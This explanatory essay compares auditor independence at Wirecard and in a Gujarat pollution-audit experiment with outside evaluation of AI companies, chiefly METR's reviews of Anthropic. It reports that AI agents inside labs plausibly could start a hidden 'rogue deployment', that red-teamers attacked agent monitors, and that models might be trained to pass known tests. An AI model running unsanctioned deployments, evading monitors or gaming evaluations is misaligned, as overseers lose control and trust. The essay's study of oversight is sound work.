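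FREP's failure is harder to blame on a conflict of interest. ESMA found that FREP was independent of the government, Wirecard and EY, but that it had not been thorough enough with the allegations that journalists and a whistleblower made while it was examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts. FREP also didn't select Wirecard's accounts for the next three years for examination. Independence removes a reason to ignore problems, but a verifier also needs enough skepticism to ask for evidence such as bank statements.

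### The regulator and the reporters

BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded to the 2019 articles partly by investigating Wirecard's critics. On February 18 it banned short selling of Wirecard shares for two months. It had never done this for a single company before, according to BusinessLive's *Germany bans Wirecard ‘shorting’ as prosecutors probe journalist* (2019). Munich prosecutors said the same day that they were investigating a *Financial Times* journalist. The newspaper called any allegation of market manipulation "baseless and false".

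In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists. By then, a surveillance unit at the Frankfurt exchange had reviewed more than half of the trading in Wirecard shares and found no clear evidence of manipulation, according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). Bloomberg adds that BaFin had access to more trading data than the exchange did.

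BaFin's question was legitimate, because a trader who knows a damaging article is coming can profit from it. BaFin also asked FREP in February to examine Wirecard's latest half-year accounts. But an article can be true even if somebody traded on it, and whether it was true mattered far more to Wirecard's shareholders than whether somebody had. After the collapse, BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, called what had happened at Wirecard "plain vanilla, old-fashioned criminal behaviour", according to City AM's *Head of German regulator calls Wirecard fraud a ‘massive criminal act’*.

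Wirecard didn't hire BaFin, but some of the regulator's staff had a personal financial interest in the company. ESMA found that members of the team responsible for market abuse had traded securities related to Wirecard, and that BaFin lacked information about which shares its employees owned. It also criticized BaFin for reporting to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, though it saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered. ESMA wasn't fully independent in judging BaFin either, since it had issued a positive opinion on BaFin's ban on short selling Wirecard shares in 2019.

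### An experiment with pollution auditors

To measure how much difference independence makes, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat got their auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The Wirecard case can't show this difference, because nobody knows what another auditor would have found.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings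 they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
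- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the same engineers made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. They found 56% of pollution readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85%. The difference of 29 percentage points came from auditors falsely reporting that plants were obeying the law.

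When the auditors measured particles in smoke, they put most plants just under the limit. They reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just under the limit, where the plant passes and the reading doesn't look suspiciously low.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new one. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

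Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some plants polluted so heavily that the standard deviations were very large, so even 0.21 of one is a substantial drop. For one common measure of water pollution, which has a legal limit of 30 milligrams per liter, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment.

Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had the most reason to cut pollution, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings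 roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

### Which parts worked, and where else they might

Every plant in the new system got all four parts, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, too few in each to measure the effects reliably.

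The parts also depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor subject to back-checks has a reason to be lenient, because a lenient reputation brings in business. And an auditor assigned by lottery can't do honest work for a fee that doesn't cover the laboratory bill.

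Some separate evidence supports paying for accuracy. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the timing of the bonuses, so something else that changed at those plants that January could have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to other industries or countries. The conflict of interest is common, since the audited company hires its own auditor in every audit market they know of. But Gujarat had a physical quantity that a second engineer could measure again, dozens of audit firms, and a regulator that actually shut off plants' electricity. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have started colluding with the engineers who checked them.

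In financial auditing, a random assignment might need to last several years, because a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Random assignment and the central pool should transfer most easily to other fields, since they would remove the incentive to please the client even where nobody can repeat a measurement exactly.

### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that AI companies undergo something closer to a financial audit. In what they call frontier AI auditing, third parties rigorously verify leading developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep but secure access to nonpublic information.

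They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a favorable report on one model can be accurate and still mislead. A company might carefully control its public chatbot but also have an internal model with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's computers. It might also add a new tool to the chatbot a week after the audit.

No single audit can rule out every problem, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions.

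| Level | Auditor's time and access | What an outsider can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal information | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | Much of what the company told the auditor |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; internal documents, staff interviews and deeper access to key systems | Where the auditor looked, the company did what it said it did | Systems the auditor didn't sample; determined concealment |
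| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to models and records | The company is very unlikely to be hiding a major training run or safety gap | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate teams | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it has strong reasons to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

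An AAL-1 auditor would probably have tested a model and learned nothing about whether OpenAI kept its promise of computing power to its Superalignment team. An AAL-2 auditor, who can see records of how a company divides its computing power, could have compared the team's share with the announced 20%.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level audits had reached by the end of 2025. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at that level. Most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the companies had substantial influence over what they tested, when, and what they could publish.

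They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 might be achievable by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

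The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that assess AI systems, and these organizations could win work if companies followed its advice. That is a reason for caution about how urgently the paper says companies need audits. It matters less for the definitions of the levels, which readers can judge for themselves and which make modest claims for current audits.

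The word "audit" may be too strong for the lowest level, AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some fields wouldn't call such a limited exercise an audit. They also mention the "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors have a narrower job in mind. A company that advertises an AAL-1 audit as proof of safety would exploit the same confusion.

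### Objections to auditing AI companies

Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement. AI safety has no comparable agreed measure, so critics can reasonably ask what an auditor would check. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has settled on detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and that existing laws contain few substantive standards to audit against.

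But many safety claims are about what the company did. Auditors can check these without a numerical measure of safety, though vague claims would still be hard to check. They can find out whether staff tested the model the company actually released, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the results. They can also rerun a sample of the company's tests.

A second team could also back-check the first by repeating some of its tests on the same version of the model, which would make it risky for the first team to soften its results. But two honest teams can agree and both be wrong. Each might fail 200 times to get a model to help plan a cyberattack when a more skillful team could have succeeded. AI companies might also train a model to pass tests they know about, much as Gujarat's auditors aimed for a number just below the limit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors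 to choose their own methods and keep some tests private, and companies to promise not to train models on the tests.

There may also be too few people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes evaluating frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues propose combining specialists from several organizations under one lead auditor, training academics, and letting recent company employees do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it. Under their proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company being audited.

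This would help, but independence is harder to protect when experts are scarce. Gujarat's regulator could have dropped a dishonest audit firm and still had dozens left. If only three organizations can test a model for biological dangers, dropping one removes a third of the supply. Three would still be enough to assign evaluators by lottery, which would prevent companies from choosing a lenient one. Governments could do harm by requiring more audits than good evaluators can do, because that would encourage quick, shallow work.

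Companies also worry that audits could expose their secrets. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could run it without the company's safeguards. Other businesses routinely manage similar risks when they show confidential records to financial auditors and to possible buyers, who often put a separate "clean team" in charge of the most sensitive material. An AI auditor could work on the company's premises or on its computers, and several auditors could each see a different part of the material. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tested software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its own material private. So far, they have tested it only on small models that the public doesn't use.

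These precautions protect information during the audit, but the auditor still has to tell the public something. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators see the full report, and that the company publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove. Without the auditor's confirmation, the public would have to rely on the company's account of the findings, as Wirecard's shareholders did when the company told them what KPMG had found.

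### What the law requires

The European Union goes furthest toward requiring outside assessment. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on sale, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed by January 2026.

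California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

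All three leave the company to choose and pay its evaluators, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

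## Outside evaluators at AI labs: what METR could see and say

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and reports on their risks. In 2025 and 2026 it examined Anthropic's safety claims several times. Its access and freedom to publish varied a good deal between reviews, so comparing them gives some idea of how much each of these conditions helps the public.

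METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says these companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text AI companies usually charge for. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Experience inside a lab helps an evaluator know what to ask for, but it can also mean judging former colleagues.

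METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't face the pressure on an auditor who wants to keep a client's fees. But it can't study a model that only a company's staff use unless the company gives it access, and a company that resents one review can refuse the next. Reporters who depend on interviews face the same risk.

### Outside testing before autumn 2026

METR has often tested models shortly before their release. Test results can mislead an evaluator who doesn't know how the company prepared the model, for example if the company trained it on very similar tasks. So when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. But because OpenAI supplied the answers, the evaluation still relied partly on trust in the company.

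The public report on GPT-5 left out details of the checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, who listed these redactions for METR, wrote that none of them affected its conclusions.

In the first half of 2026, METR also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which nonpublic evidence METR used, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

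Two shorter exercises tested precautions directly. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it announced a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which a company can't include in a written account of its precautions until it knows about them.

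### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are its written arguments about how dangerous its models are. In the report METR reviewed in October 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. METR warned at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. METR (2026) again received an unredacted copy for its next review, which covered a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

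METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. In May METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no", which nobody could have noticed from its summary of the results.

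METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. So an outsider fully convinced by the report would have misjudged the claim, even though METR thought it was true.

Anthropic's next report, published on August 14, ran to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model acts against its makers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from and described their review as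 "relatively lightweight".

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but wrote that none of their conclusions changed.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

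This kind of agreement won't last as models improve. A model that can't do much harm is safe even if its maker's precautions are poor, but the same precautions may be inadequate for its successor. Anyone who quotes METR as agreeing that the risk was low should also give METR's reason.

Since Anthropic let such criticism through, it probably wouldn't veto a review just for being unfavorable. It's harder to say how it would have treated a much more damaging review, because outsiders might never have heard of one it blocked.

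### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

From August 12 to October 29, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

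This was far more access than METR had for the misalignment review, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of their scores.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

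| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times |

The index combines scores from many benchmarks. METR gave its main result a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, but Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the other assumptions METR tried fitted the data about equally well. A pace 1.1 times the old one would hardly be an acceleration, so a reader with only the public evidence could reasonably be less sure than METR that the pace had doubled.

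METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold gain for each researcher can produce a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose a project used to need 12 days of a researcher's work and 12 days of waiting for computers to train a model. If AI cuts the researcher's part to one day, the project takes 13 days instead of 24, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did all the researcher's work instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

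Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That is a fair summary for a general reader, but it omits that the finding covers only well-specified tasks. Many of those tasks have clear answers, and Lorica notes that progress on them may not translate to more complicated real work.

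### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements about this speedup. In the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

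METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 by one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence was literally consistent with that estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody could measure the speedup precisely enough to know whether it was above or below 2. Similarly, a man whose bathroom scale reads 197 pounds, and is often off by 10 pounds either way, can honestly say that he weighs about 200, but the reading isn't precise enough for him to know that he doesn't yet weigh 200.

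The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the longer assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had by July 15 were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. By November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, had written that it "looks like" Anthropic had crossed the threshold, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

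Anthropic could reasonably defend its August wording. If its overall pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than two. But this argument depends on two very uncertain estimates that METR made for October. It would have been a good argument to publish in August alongside the private estimate and its range.

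On November 10, in an amended filing for a sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold covers expected speedups as well as observed ones, so the filing doesn't show that the August sentence was false. But it does mean that readers in August needed to know what Anthropic expected as well as what it had measured.

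### What readers lose to redaction

Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from both of METR's November publications. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but it said Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

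On October 14, METR had set out its own terms for such work. They allowed it to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without these disclosures, a reader might have taken the benchmark analysis for METR's whole case and wondered why its conclusion was so confident.

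The redactions prevent anyone else from checking that conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other specialists might have read it differently. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic told METR that it had removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, publishing the removed material could speed up an unsafe race. The redactions would also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

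Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, also asked for the evidence, writing to Anthropic on November 27 about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Mowshowitz, who thought it was worth accepting the redactions to get the report, supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

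A committee of politicians might leak the material or be unable to interpret it. Anthropic could instead show it to a second group of evaluators under the same confidentiality terms, and let them publish only whether they agreed with METR. That would help check METR's judgment while revealing almost nothing to competitors.

White also wrote that Anthropic "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions. This agreement adds limited support because it is not clearly an admission against Anthropic's own interest. Faster progress is worrying for safety, but it also makes the company more attractive to potential investors.

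### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model develop during training and talk directly to the people making decisions about it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first arrangement on September 18. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

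Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The sums look less worrying for Accenture as a whole than for Faculty, which is doing the work. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, but it could easily be a large share of Faculty's.

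Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. It can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

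| | Misalignment review (October 20) | Acceleration assessment (November 5) | Embedded METR team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose METR | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What METR could see | The internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 staff, but not the unreleased models themselves | Roughly what an employee can |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could veto the review or redact anything | Could redact nonpublic information | Can redact some sensitive findings but not veto conclusions |

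Anthropic can no longer suppress an unwelcome review, since it has lost its veto, and that is an improvement. But more access without narrower redaction rights may help the public less than it appears to. For the November assessment, METR saw far more than it had for the October review, but it also had to withhold far more.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it still chooses them. Pollution audits in Gujarat became more honest when auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to back-checks. Embedded evaluation has no settled equivalent of these measures. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as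 well as access. Her company was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

Embedded evaluators can publish a warning, but Anthropic writes that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", so the company decides whether to release them. A warning can still make a release damaging to the company, especially if it appears beforehand. METR's November verdict on the models Anthropic had by July 15 came almost four months after that date. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, in those months it made as much progress as it previously would have in over seven.

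### Is METR an effective check on Anthropic?

Someone who doubts it could point out that METR has accepted Anthropic's overall rating of the risk in each of the three reviews below.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Very low risk from automated research (February 2026) | Agreed | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| Low risk from misalignment (August 2026) | Agreed, as a best guess | The report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
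| Low risk from automated research (August 2026) | Agreed | The report understated the acceleration |

METR's agreement with Anthropic could come from a captured evaluator, or from an honest one if the risks really were low. METR's criticisms fit the honest explanation better. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic is unlikely to have written that one of Anthropic's reports did not support its conclusion, or that another understated a speedup. METR also gave reasons for its agreement that outsiders can partly check, such as the results of its own tests on released models.

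The doubts about METR's dependence on access are harder to answer. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for its most distinctive work, and the field is small and friendly, so a public quarrel would be unpleasant even when no money is involved. METR may never have softened a finding for these reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell. They would learn the most from its conduct if it concluded that a company's risk was unacceptably high and the company let it say so.

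Companies have legitimate worries about giving evaluators access. An evaluator that holds secrets from several competing labs is an attractive target, and a serious leak could end such access for all evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed no sensitive information had been exposed.

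METR also depends on employees who feel free to talk. It interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic, and their candor matters more when evaluators can't inspect everything themselves. The dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals may have made staff at other labs more guarded too.

Accident investigations may test outside evaluation better than routine reviews do, because outsiders already know that something went wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames two incidents involving the company's models partly on "a failure of operational security" and says the company plans an independent review by METR. Questions about whether OpenAI limited METR's audit of the Hugging Face break-in suggest that access can be a problem in these investigations too.

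Other labs have made a general commitment to outside scrutiny. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A lab could keep that pledge by lending an evaluator its unreleased models for three months, or by sending one a finished report to comment on. Outsiders will need to ask each company which it has done, and what it had the power to cut from the evaluator's published findings or comments.
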